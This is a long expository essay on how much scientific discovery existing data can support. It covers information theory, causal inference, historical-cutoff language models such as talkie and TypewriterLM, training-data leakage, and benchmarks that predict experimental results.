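In 2023 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a reply, accepting that an AI could learn a good deal from a few frames. If the apple turned slightly between frames, for example, the AI could work out that the red patch was a solid, three-dimensional object. But Newton's theory also implies that two apples attract each other, and a webcam could not detect this. The force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder.

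In ten seconds, this attraction would move each apple about a billionth of a metre, while one pixel of a webcam image might cover a millimetre. (The figure for the movement in titotal's essay is a tenth of this because of an arithmetic error.) Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

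Three frames also contain little information about the fall itself. At 30 frames a second they span a fifteenth of a second, in which a dropped apple falls about two centimetres. The three positions give one number, the apple's acceleration, to within perhaps 10 or 20 percent. Many theories fit that number. The camera might be in an accelerating rocket, or the ground might pull on everything equally. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in the picture.

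Einstein's thought experiment about the lift strengthens titotal's case. An AI that understood general relativity perfectly would know that three frames of a falling apple can't rule out that the apple is in an accelerating rocket.

The best replies from readers were about the rest of the picture. Shadows, highlights and drops of water on the apple's skin contain information about light, and Einstein reached relativity through the theory of light. But a webcam records only three broad bands of colour, too few to reconstruct a spectrum. Titotal had also illustrated the essay with computer graphics, made by software that did not include general relativity. One reader answered that a person must have made the pictures, so the AI could consider what kind of universe contains people who draw apples. This is a fair point, but the evidence would then come from the artist's existence rather than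 the apple's fall.

An image can contain many bits without revealing much about the laws of physics. Other readers argued that the laws might fit into a kilobyte while an image contains megabytes, but most of those bits describe things like the pattern on the apple's skin. As titotal points out, a 400-megapixel photograph taken in the dark with the lens cap on is no more useful than one from a toy camera. A program that reproduced the frames from the laws of physics would also have to specify the planet, the apple and the position of the camera. Specifying these would probably take many more bits than the laws themselves, so a program based on a cruder theory of moving red patches might well be shorter overall.

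Another reader doubted that Newton's theory is simpler than Einstein's, since Einstein's equations may look complicated only to people who take flat space for granted. The comparison again depends on the choice of programming language, because general relativity is short in a language with curved geometry built in. In reply, titotal accepted that general relativity may have been the simplest theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and motion, but pointed out that an AI with three frames would not know those things. The reader agreed that this knowledge made the theory more natural, and did not defend the claim about three frames.

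Yudkowsky and titotal are mostly defending different claims. Yudkowsky's is that a perfect reasoner would list general relativity as a hypothesis. This is true of Solomonoff's predictor, but only because it lists every theory that a program can express before it sees any frames at all. The essay by titotal argues that the reasoner could not know the theory to be true, or even give it a high probability, and this is also right. The rule for comparing two theories, A and B, after seeing some data is:

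P(A | data) ÷ P(B | data) = [P(data | A) ÷ P(data | B)] × [P(A) ÷ P(B)]

If both theories give the data the same probability, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the data do not change which theory is more probable. For an apple falling near the ground, Newton's and Einstein's predictions differ by about one part in a billion at most, so even millions of webcam frames could not distinguish them. The comparison then depends only on the initial weights, and a theory that takes 20 more bits to write down starts about a million times less probable.

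Making up that difference takes 20 bits of evidence from a case where the theories' predictions differ, such as Mercury's orbit. Having a theory on the list also helps in finding such evidence, because a reasoner that had already thought of general relativity could work out that it should look at Mercury.

### What analysis cannot add

The same limit applies to every kind of analysis. Information theorists use a quantity called mutual information, written I, for the average number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Let W be some fact about the world, D the data, and A the result of analysing D and nothing else. Then:

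I(W; A) ≤ I(W; D)

Analyzing data cannot add information about the world beyond what the data already implied, because anyone who has the data can carry out the analysis. This principle is called the data-processing inequality.

Suppose a disease has four equally common causes, and two of them always produce a fever while the others never do. Identifying a patient's cause takes two bits, but a record of who had a fever supplies only one. No analysis of that record can narrow a patient's possible causes to fewer than two. The protein measurements that Amodei describes have the same problem, because they do not show which cells the proteins came from.

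A doctor who knows that one of the causes occurs only in summer might do better by looking up the date of each case. This does not violate the inequality, because the doctor has added the dates and some knowledge of the disease. The inequality therefore does not rule out Swanson's method of combining separate papers.

### Theories that fit the same data

Underdetermination is the situation in which two or more incompatible hypotheses fit the same data equally well. Suppose an object has travelled 0, 1 and 4 metres at times 0, 1 and 2. The obvious rule is that the distance is t², but this formula also fits, whatever the value of c:

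t² + c · t(t − 1)(t − 2)

The extra term is zero at all three times. At time 3 the formula gives 9 metres if c is 0 and 15 if c is 1, so a fourth measurement would decide between those two. But someone could then add a new term that is zero at all four times. *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* concludes more generally that n measurements always fit some polynomial of degree n − 1 exactly, so physicists must have had a reason other than fit to choose a quadratic law for falling bodies. The obvious reason is simplicity. Solomonoff's weights also favour simplicity, but this preference is an assumption about the world, not something learned from the data.

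In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem explained why even a failed prediction may not settle a question. Scientists always need several hypotheses to make a prediction, including some about how their instruments work. If the prediction fails, they learn that at least one hypothesis is wrong, but not which. In 1850, for instance, Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, whereas Newton's theory that light consists of particles had implied the opposite. Duhem pointed out that the experiment refuted Newton's assumptions only as a group, so someone could keep the particles and change the other assumptions. Einstein reintroduced particles of light in 1905, governed by different laws.

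In 1951, the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine argued that people can keep any belief, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs. For example, astronomers kept Newton's law of gravity by proposing that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. They were right, but they were wrong when they proposed another to explain the orbit of Mercury.

Quine's argument is logically sound, but it exaggerates the difficulty scientists face. Most of the changes needed to save a failed theory are absurd, and most serious rival theories make different predictions about something observable. Sunken land bridges and drifting continents explained the same fossils, for example, but implied different things about the ocean floor. In such cases, the data are insufficient only until someone checks a point on which the predictions differ. Questions about cause and effect,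 however, can remain open no matter how much data of the same kind scientists collect.

### Cause and effect

Suppose researchers record how much people exercise, X, and how healthy they are, Y. Both are on scales with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, variance being a measure of how spread out the values are. Suppose also that exercise improves health in this way:

Y = 0.6X + noise

The noise stands for everything else that affects health. It is unrelated to X and, like X, normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.64. The variance of Y is then 0.6² × 1 + 0.64 = 1, and the correlation between exercise and health is 0.6.

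Now suppose that health affects exercise instead, perhaps because ill people stay at home:

X = 0.6Y + noise

With a variance of 1 for Y and 0.64 for the noise, X again has a variance of 1 and the correlation is again 0.6. The means, variances and correlation of two quantities fully determine their joint distribution when it is normal, so the two models produce data with exactly the same distribution. A billion more records would give a very precise estimate of the correlation but no evidence for one model over the other.

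The models predict different results from an intervention. If researchers choose people at random and set their exercise to 2, average health rises to 1.2 if exercise causes health, but stays at 0 if health causes exercise. A hidden cause that affects both, such as income, could also produce the correlation, and then changing one would not change the other.

| What is true | Average Y among people who happen to have X = 2 | Average Y after setting X to 2 | Average X after setting Y to 2 |
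|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise (X) causes health (Y) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Health (Y) causes exercise (X) | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| A hidden cause affects both | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

Solomonoff's predictor could learn from these records to predict further records almost perfectly, but a doctor still could not use it to decide whether to prescribe exercise. Its accuracy is guaranteed only for more data from the same source, and an intervention such as prescribing exercise changes the source. An early reader of *That Alien Message* similarly objected that the AI would need to drop a rock and compare it with one that nobody had dropped.

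### Assumptions that can replace an experiment

Researchers can sometimes find causes without intervening if they make further assumptions. In the simplest case, they know that the exercise came before the change in health, so the change in health could not have caused the exercise, although a hidden cause could still explain both.

The shape of the noise can also help identify which variable is the cause. Suppose X is 1 or −1 on the toss of a coin, and the noise is 0.8 or −0.8 on the toss of another. If Y = 0.6X + noise, Y is equally likely to be 1.4, −0.2, 0.2 or −1.4. The means, variances and correlation are the same as before, but the reversed model, X = 0.6Y + noise, no longer works. Its noise would have to be 0.16 when Y is 1.4 and 1.12 when Y is −0.2, so it would not be independent of Y, as the model requires. The data therefore favour the model in which X causes Y.

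Shohei Shimizu and colleagues proved in 2006 that this method works in general for linear systems with non-normal noise and no hidden causes. The method fails on the exercise example only because the noise there is exactly normal. Real noise is seldom exactly normal, but when it is close to normal, researchers need a lot of data to tell the two causal directions apart.

A third variable can also reveal the direction of causation. Rain and a sprinkler on a timer are unrelated, but on mornings when the lawn is wet, the sprinkler is more likely to have run if there was no rain. This pattern is expected if both rain and the sprinkler wet the lawn. If the wet lawn caused both, they would normally be related across all mornings.

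Existing data may even contain something very close to an experiment. People inherit one version of a gene or another more or less at random, much as patients in a trial receive a drug or a placebo. Doctors knew that people with more HDL, the so-called good cholesterol, had fewer heart attacks. In 2012 Benjamin Voight, Sekar Kathiresan and colleagues studied people with a gene variant that raises HDL. If HDL were protective, the carriers should have had about 13 percent fewer heart attacks, but they had about as many as everyone else. The same year, a trial in nearly 16,000 patients found that dalcetrapib, a drug that raises HDL, did not prevent heart attacks either.

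In the HDL case, data on people's genes and heart attacks pointed to the same answer as an expensive trial. But researchers had to assume that the genetic variant affected the heart only through HDL, and they could not fully check this with the same data. Such an assumption usually comes from knowledge of biology, much of which rests on earlier experiments.

### How many experiments are enough

When assumptions are not enough, researchers may need only a few experiments. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) considers N variables, any of which might affect others. In each experiment, researchers set some of the variables at random and observe the rest. If they can randomise only one variable at a time, N − 1 experiments are enough to find all the causal relations, and in the worst case all of them are necessary. If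 they can randomise any number at once, they need only log₂ N + 1, rounded down. For 16 variables this is five experiments instead of 15, and for 1,024 it is 11 instead of 1,023.

Testing many pairs of variables at once reduces the number of experiments needed. Randomising one variable cuts it off from its usual causes. If a second variable still changes along with it, the first must affect the second. If not, either the second affects the first or the two have no direct link, and researchers need to examine the pair again. So for every pair, they need at least one experiment in which they randomise one variable and leave the other alone.

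To arrange this for 16 variables, researchers can number them in binary from 0000 to 1111. In the first experiment they randomise every variable whose first digit is 1, in the second every variable whose second digit is 1, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, at least one of the four experiments randomises one variable and not the other. But researchers randomise variable 1111 every time, so they never see what normally affects it unless they add a fifth round in which they only observe.

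Laboratories often can't randomise half of the variables at once. For a limit of k variables per experiment, where k is less than half of N, Eberhardt and colleagues give the number as:

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) · log₂ k

With 16 variables, researchers need seven experiments if they can randomise up to four at a time, five if there is no limit, and 15 if they randomise one at a time.

These results hold only if there are no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in which cases researchers observe. Each experiment must also produce enough data to show for certain which variables are related, so one "experiment" might involve thousands of patients. For systems of N variables with hidden causes, Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that N experiments on single variables, or 2 log₂ N experiments on several variables at once, would be enough. For 16 variables, that would be 16 experiments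 or eight.

The results support the view that observation alone is not always enough, because in the worst case even two variables need an experiment. But they also show how much a few well-designed experiments can replace. Experiments already run count towards the total, so an archive of old trials might contain everything needed to identify the causes.

### Missing answers and answers nobody can extract

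An archive may not answer a question because it doesn't contain the answer, or because nobody knows how to extract it. Codebreakers deal with both problems, and the one-time pad is an example of the first. A spy shifts each letter of a message by a random amount shared only with the recipient, and never reuses those amounts. If an enemy intercepts the letters QXB, the original could be YES, NOT or any other three letters. The intercepted text doesn't make any of them more likely than before, so no computer can recover the message from it.

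In 1977 the inventors of the RSA cipher challenged readers of *Scientific American* to decode a message. To do so, readers had to find the two prime numbers whose product was a published 129-digit number. Only one pair of primes has that product, so the published information already implied the answer. One of the inventors estimated that finding the primes would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994 about 600 volunteers found them, using some 1,600 computers and a method that mathematicians had invented since the challenge.

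The data-processing inequality implies that a one-time pad cannot be broken, but it does not show how hard RSA is to break, because it ignores how much computation an attack takes. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this omission makes the standard theory misleading about what people and AI systems can learn. One of its examples is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself. It came to play better than any human, yet by the standard measures it learned almost nothing, because the rules are short and already determine which moves are good.

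Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. The same data can contain a lot of structure for one observer and look like noise to another. By this measure, computation can create information. A mathematician who derives a theorem from known axioms learns something new, although the axioms already implied it. AI's successes in mathematics are largely of this kind, and so is astronomers' discovery of planets by reanalysing old Kepler data. The exercise records are more like a message encrypted with a one-time pad, because no amount of computation on them would show which way the causation runs.

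It can be hard to tell whether existing data can settle a question, partly because records that are useless separately may be informative together. In 1942 Soviet printers duplicated thousands of pages of one-time pads, which held the random numbers used to encrypt messages. Each message on its own still revealed nothing, but when two messages had used the same page, American codebreakers could subtract one from the other to cancel the random numbers. They eventually read parts of about 3,000 messages.

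If two plausible models fit a dataset equally well but give different answers to a question, as the models of exercise and health do, researchers can conclude that the data do not settle it. They have no equally general way to show that they have found every pattern in a dataset, because no program can compute the length of the shortest description of every possible dataset. Someone who searches an archive and finds nothing therefore often cannot tell whether they need new data or a better method of analysis.

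## Testing how much later science earlier records contain

It is easier to judge what an old archive contained than what today's contains, because we now know what scientists discovered next. Several groups have therefore built tests in which they hide everything published after a chosen date, or the result of a single study, and see whether a program can supply what they hid.

A success in such a test is more informative than a failure. If the program finds the answer, and nobody accidentally gave it that answer, the earlier record must have contained enough to find it. If the program fails, the record may have lacked the necessary information, or the program may have been too weak to use it.

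### Predicting materials from old abstracts

A thermoelectric material turns a temperature difference into electricity. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, tested whether old abstracts could have been used to identify the materials that scientists would later study for this purpose. They collected 3.3 million abstracts published between 1922 and 2018 and kept about 1.5 million on inorganic materials. A program gave every word a list of 200 numbers and adjusted the lists to predict which words were likely to appear near one another. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists. No chemistry was programmed in, but the lists for the elements formed groups resembling those in the periodic table.

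The researchers then ranked materials by how closely each material's list matched the one for "thermoelectric". A material could rank high without ever sharing an abstract with that word if it often appeared near terms such as "band gap" that also appear near known thermoelectrics. This resembles Swanson's method of linking two subjects through a third, except that the program uses thousands of intermediate terms at once.

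To check the ranking, they used quantum-mechanical calculations of each material's power factor, a measure of how much electrical power it could deliver. The ten top-ranked materials that no abstract had linked to thermoelectrics had an average power factor 2.4 times that of known thermoelectrics. That is encouraging, but the power factor doesn't account for heat conduction, which must also be low in a good thermoelectric.

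For the historical test, the researchers trained 18 versions of the program, each on the abstracts available by a different year from 2001 to 2018. On average, the 50 top-ranked materials were eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. Part of this advantage came from avoiding obviously unsuitable materials, such as ordinary metals. The top 50 were only three times as likely to be studied as random materials with a band gap, which metals lack. Copper gallium telluride was in the top five of the list based on abstracts up to 2008, and in 2012 a team reported that it was a very good thermoelectric.

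Copper gallium telluride turned out to work, but the main result counts any material that somebody later studied, even if it performed badly. Scientists' habits and contacts also affect which materials they study. *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023) shows how much these influences matter. It used the same 1.5 million articles, a cutoff of 2001 and about 100,000 candidate compounds, but its program also considered who had written about what. The program moved at random through a network of papers, going from a material to an author who had worked on it, then to another material that author had studied. It gave a high rank to materials that it often reached from the word "thermoelectric".

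Across three properties, predictions that took account of the scientists were on average twice as accurate as those that did not. Who has worked on a material does not affect its physics, so the extra accuracy must come largely from predicting where scientists would look next.

The historical test can also penalise the most useful suggestions. Anubhav Jain, one of the leaders of the 2019 study, told Berkeley Lab that the method can find "things that people should study but haven't studied so far". If the program had suggested an excellent material in 2001 that everyone later ignored, the test would have counted it as a mistake. To find out how many such materials the abstracts point to, researchers would have to make and measure them.

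### Hassabis's proposal and the Einstein Test

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a much harder test. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he suggested training a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could rediscover general relativity, 张 reports. He thinks this would be a good test of whether a system has general intelligence.

A 1911 cutoff makes the task easier than it sounds, because the model's training data could include Einstein's 1907 argument that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. Zahavy thinks language models cannot make the step to that idea, and a fair test of it would need a cutoff before 1907. With a 1911 cutoff, the model would still have to get from there to the right equations, which took Einstein until 1915.

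In May 2026 David Benrimoh, David Harel and three colleagues published a fuller plan, called the Einstein Test. A committee of experts would choose a past breakthrough without telling the system's developers which one, and assemble everything known before it. The system could train on this material and consult it during the test. A second team would describe the problem scientists faced at the time. To pass, the system would have to produce a solution formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

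The system could also ask for experiments. If scientists of the period could have done the experiment, the team would provide the results. If not, the system could devise its own approach, and the team would have to carry it out. This makes the Einstein Test a fairer test of a machine scientist than Hassabis's version, since Einstein's contemporaries could run experiments too. But a pass would not show that the answer was in the existing record, because the system might have requested the measurement that the record lacked. Publishing a list of the experiments it requested would help readers judge whether it had.

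Benrimoh and his colleagues worry that the description of the problem could guide the system towards the answer, and one of their own examples could do this. They suggest that a system rediscovering special relativity might have to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed this when the theory was published in 1905, and the first direct measurement came in 1938. A system told that moving clocks run slow would already have one of the theory's most surprising conclusions.

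### Models trained only on old text

Nobody has run either test in full, but several groups have built historical-cutoff models, which are language models trained only on text written before a chosen date. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained Machina Mirabilis to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. It has 3.3 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900.

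Hla described observations to the model, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. According to 张, it once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in separate packets of energy. Most of its other answers failed. It could write plausible sentences in the style of old physics books but did not follow up its better ideas or work out how the observations were related.

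The largest of these models to attract wide attention is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because older works are out of copyright in the United States.

They also trained a "modern twin" of the same design on web text, using the same amount of computation. The twin did better on standard tests, but removing questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered cut the difference by about half. The two models performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic.

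In one test, Levine and colleagues gave models trained on old text a few short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked them to write new ones. The models had 100 attempts at each problem and solved a few of the simplest. In one case, talkie was given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus. Digital computers did not exist in 1930, so the model had applied what it learned from old text to something that text could not have described, though few people would call the result a discovery.

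Levine and colleagues also want to test whether such a model can come up with inventions made after its cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter, patented in 1935, or Alan Turing's 1936 account of a general computing machine. They have not reported any such rediscovery. They did measure talkie's surprisal, or how improbable a text is according to the model, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This confirms that the model lacks most later knowledge, but does not show how much of it a better model could have worked out.

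A third model, TypewriterLM, has a cutoff of 1913 and 7.24 billion parameters. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) trained it on 54 billion tokens, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. They have tested its general ability and knowledge of history but have not asked it to make discoveries.

Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3 from 2020, in the summer of 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still listed talkie among the largest historical models. *SciTBERT* (2026) extends the method to recent text. It describes 13 models trained on scientific papers, patents and web text, one with a cutoff at the end of each year from 2013 to 2025. This text is plentiful, and most of it was digital from the start. The models could show how much the science of 2020 depended on the papers of 2019, but they only fill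 in missing words in short passages, so they could not write out a new theory.

### Leaks from the future

Keeping later knowledge out of the training text has proved difficult. When talkie was asked who was president of the United States in 1936, its answer named Franklin Roosevelt and listed three of his laws, all from after its cutoff. The model also had some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Levine and colleagues had filtered the training text for anachronisms, but dates in library catalogues are sometimes wrong, and new editions of old books often have modern introductions and footnotes.

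Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to their sources. The model's information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 came from publications that had begun before 1913 and continued for decades. The catalogue dated every volume by the year its series began, so the filter let the later volumes through.

To measure how much later information had leaked into several historical models, researchers asked them about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. The model talkie gave both the correct details and the correct year for 34.5 percent of the events before its cutoff and almost none of those after it. When the year was ignored, it gave correct details for 0.9 percent of the later events, or about nine. By the same looser measure, TypewriterLM did so for at most 0.6 percent.

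These low rates are only weak evidence that the training text contains little later material. The better of TypewriterLM's two chat versions recalled only 6.2 percent of the events before its cutoff, many of which its training text must have described. That text could therefore also describe many later events that the model can't answer questions about. A test of rediscovery is also more sensitive to leaks than a history quiz. One misdated physics textbook could spoil an attempt to rediscover relativity without affecting any answer about presidents or wars.

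A model's training text can also thin out before its nominal cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a nominal cutoff of 1840. The researchers measured, year by year, how poorly it predicted the text of histories that scholars compiled later. Its error began to rise before 1840. The court chronicles that supply much of its text on the period end in 1820, because officials did not compile those of the next reign until 1856. New scientific ideas also take time to appear widely in print. A model with a 1911 cutoff would have been trained on thousands of books covering the older physics but only a few papers on the newest.

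*Time Machine Experiments* warns that telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date is not a reliable substitute for training a new one, especially when the later knowledge affects the answer indirectly. For example, a model told to reason like a physicist of 1904 has still learned which of that physicist's problems turned out to matter.

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues restate known discoveries as puzzles, without the technical terms that might remind a model of the published solution. This makes recall harder, but a model may still recognise a familiar problem in plain language. The people or programs that write the puzzles also have access to the solution, so the details they include may hint at it.

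### Why the results so far say little

The models' failures are weak evidence that the old record lacked the answers, because the models have trouble with much easier questions. A model that does no better than chance at school science was unlikely to discover quantum mechanics, whatever its training text implied. Luo and colleagues gave several of the models a multiple-choice test of school science on which guessing would score about 25 percent. Hla's model, in the version before chat training, scored 23.9 percent, TypewriterLM 27.9 percent and talkie 35.6 percent, while Qwen3, a modern model with 4 billion parameters, scored 51.6 percent. Some of the gap comes from modern topics and wording. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36 to 40 percent and Qwen3's fell from 66 to 54 percent.

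Much of the training text is also badly garbled because it comes from scanned pages. The software that reads scans confuses letters, runs columns together and inserts stray symbols. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that text from conventional scanning software was only 30 percent as useful for training as the same text copied out by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Newer software is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text. Scanning software also tends to misread equations, which a physicist would need most.

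The training text also leaves out much of the science. Einstein and Max Planck published their most important early papers in German, while these models learned mainly from English. Papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13 percent of TypewriterLM's text, although the Harvard books include some science. None of the models had access to the stored measurements from laboratories and observatories.

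Better models will fix some of this. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model that matches the first version of ChatGPT from 2022. But the systems that proved famous conjectures in 2026 are far stronger and learned from much more text. There may not be enough writing from before 1911 to train an equally strong model with today's methods. If so, Hassabis's test will have to wait for training methods that need less text. Until then, any failure could be due to a shortage of text.

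Successes would also need careful interpretation. Hla gave his model Einstein's thought experiment about the lift, which was a large hint. Tests that use the photoelectric effect have a similar problem. Physicists had known about the effect since 1887, but Philipp Lenard did not publish the most puzzling fact, that brighter light doesn't give the electrons more energy, until 1902. A model trained on text from before 1900 could learn this only from later text that leaked into its training data or from the person asking. Choosing this effect from the hundreds of unexplained observations of the time is also a hint, because whoever chose it knew that it turned out to be important.

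Even the answer about independent pulses of light may show less insight than it seems to. Newton had thought that light consists of particles, and many books of the 1800s discussed the idea. Anyone who asks a model the same question often enough and looks for hints of quantum theory will probably find some. It would be more convincing if the model produced a definite equation that it could support with reasons and use to predict a new measurement.

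Modern AI systems also influence these models after pretraining. To make talkie follow instructions, Levine and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 score its answers, and they later trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier version trained this way wrote in the numbered lists typical of the modern web. Hla's chat version was trained on answers written by a modern model. If a modern model trained on Einstein's work scores answers about gravity, it may give higher scores to those that resemble Einstein's, and training on these scores can then teach the historical model ideas it could not have learned from its text.

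TypewriterLM has the strictest protection against this. Luo and colleagues limited its example answers to words from a particular passage of old text, plus common words such as "the". They still used modern models to write some of the questions and to select the best examples. These precautions matter more for a test of discovery than for a chatbot that imitates the past, because one well-placed hint can supply most of a discovery.

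### Predicting the results of experiments

In a more modest test, researchers withhold only a study's result and have a program predict it from a description of the methods. This requires no special model, and researchers can compare the program's predictions with those of human experts.

Bradley Love's group at University College London ran the best-known test of this kind, called BrainBench. They took abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and had experts, and in some cases GPT-4, write a second version of each that changed only the result. For example, a brain region might become less active instead of more active. The researchers measured how well a language model predicted the text of each version and counted the better-predicted one as the model's choice. The models chose the real abstract 81.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 63.4 percent for the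 171 neuroscientists who took the test. Guessing would have scored 50 percent.

The models might have seen the real abstracts during training. Love's group checked for the unusually confident predictions that memorised text tends to produce and found none. They later trained a very small model, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, which could not have included the results of 2023 unless somebody had published them early. This model did about as well as the human experts, so memorisation is unlikely to explain all of the larger models' performance.

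Love took the results as a sign that much of science follows existing patterns and is not truly new. This would support the view that the record is underused, but the abstracts may make the task too easy. Scientists write the opening sentences of an abstract after they know the result, and naturally mention the background that makes it seem important. Accuracy fell sharply when Love's group showed the models only the sentences containing the results, so the models were using the background and methods. But the test can't show whether the models reasoned soundly about an experiment or picked up hints from how the abstract introduced it.

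Luke Hewitt and colleagues avoided this problem by using the materials from experiments instead of finished abstracts. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with about 105,000 participants in all. In a typical experiment, some people read a message and others did not, and everyone then answered the same question. The researchers had GPT-4 answer in the role of many different Americans, and used the difference between the groups' average answers as its prediction.

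The correlation between the predicted and actual sizes of the 476 effects was 0.85. Members of the public who forecast the same effects reached 0.79. For studies that had not been published when GPT-4's training data ended, the correlation was 0.90, so GPT-4 was not simply recalling results. It did much worse on larger studies that compared many ways of changing the same attitude or behaviour, and it tended to overestimate effect sizes. Opinion surveys are also an unusually favourable case, because the internet is full of text in which people react to arguments, and nothing comparable exists for, say, the reactions of yeast to a new drug.

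Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested how well a version of GPT-4.1 could predict results in AI research. For each question, the model was given two ideas for improving an AI system and had to pick the one that had done better on a standard set of tests. The 1,585 test questions came from papers published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended. Wen's team had trained the model further on about 6,000 earlier comparisons, and they let it search for related papers.

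The system was right 64.4 percent of the time on ideas about language processing, compared with 48.9 percent for human experts, who did no better than guessing. It reached 77 percent on the whole test. Other leading models of the time scored no better than chance, even when they could search the same papers. This suggests that the literature contained useful evidence about which ideas work, but that a model needed thousands of examples of past outcomes to learn how to use it. The system's accuracy was 63.6 percent on ideas that nobody had yet published, including some that an AI system had proposed. This lower figure is probably the better guide to how such a system would do in a laboratory, where nobody has filtered out the ideas that didn't lead to a paper.

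SciPredict, a more recent test, has 405 tasks drawn from new studies in 33 specialised fields of physics, chemistry and biology. The models scored between 14 and 26 percent, and human experts scored about 20 percent. These scores aren't directly comparable with BrainBench's, where guessing scores 50 percent, but they suggest that most of the studies' results were not easy to predict from what was known.

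SciPredict also tested whether experts and models could tell which outcomes were predictable without running the experiment. Experts predicted about 80 percent of outcomes correctly when they thought them highly predictable, but only 5 percent when they thought them unpredictable. The models' accuracy was about 20 percent regardless of their confidence. On BrainBench, however, models were more accurate when they were more confident. This difference matters because a laboratory can skip an experiment only if it knows which predictions to trust.

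### Choosing an answer and producing one

A test like BrainBench gives the program two possible findings, one of which is true. A scientist starts with a much longer list, most of it unwritten. Suppose an experiment could have 1,024 different outcomes. A program could look for the true one by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the true outcome would have to win ten rounds. If it won each round with a probability of 0.814, the models' average score on BrainBench, and the rounds were independent, its chance of winning them all would be:

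0.814¹⁰ ≈ 0.13

A program that picks the right abstract four times out of five would therefore find the right outcome only about one time in eight. The true figure could be higher, because real comparisons would not be independent and many of the 1,024 outcomes would be easy to rule out. But the calculation assumes that somebody has already listed the outcomes. In BrainBench, the person who wrote the false version also knew the true one, so the two versions together showed exactly which feature of the result was in question.

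Language models show a similar gap in their writing. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions about English texts from 1831 to 1930. Some questions required a model to write a short passage that a particular kind of writer might have produced at the time. The researchers then gave the model a multiple-choice question whose options included the authentic passage and the model's own weak answers. Models trained to reason at length could usually reject their own answers.

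The form of the test changed which models did best. When Underwood and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the authentic answers, talkie did best among the models they could measure this way. When the models had to write answers themselves, historical models like talkie could not match commercial ones.

These questions are about historical writing, so they are only indirect evidence about science. A high score for choosing between stated results does not show that the program would have generated the right result by itself, let alone the experiment. In all the prediction tests, people had already decided what to study and measure.

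Prediction can still save work. A laboratory with a hundred possible experiments could use a program to decide which to run first, even if the program's predictions were right only 64 percent of the time. Letting the prediction replace the experiment would be risky, though. A program trained on cardiologists' papers from the 1980s would probably have predicted that patients would benefit from the heart drugs that the later trial showed to be dangerous.

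### Research ideas before and after the work

People who judge a research proposal have to predict whether the idea will work. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford measured how good these predictions are. In a study published in 2024, experts in language technology and a language model each proposed research ideas. Other experts, who didn't know where the ideas came from, rated the model's as more novel.

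In a second study in 2025, the researchers randomly assigned each of 43 experts to carry out an idea from one source or the other. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper about it. A new group of reviewers scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

On a ten-point scale, the overall score fell by about two points for the model's ideas and by a little over half a point for the human ones. The model's ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored slightly higher on several measures. With only 43 projects, that small final difference could be chance. The larger fall for the model's ideas is better established, because it also appeared in the scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness.

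Reviewers who had only a proposal could judge whether it sounded new and plausible. Once they had a paper, they could see whether the method beat existing ones and whether the experiments were thorough enough to show it. Silver and Sutton worried that human judges would undervalue good ideas from machines, but these reviewers overvalued weak ones. A model trained on their initial scores for the proposals would have learned to write proposals that impress reviewers.

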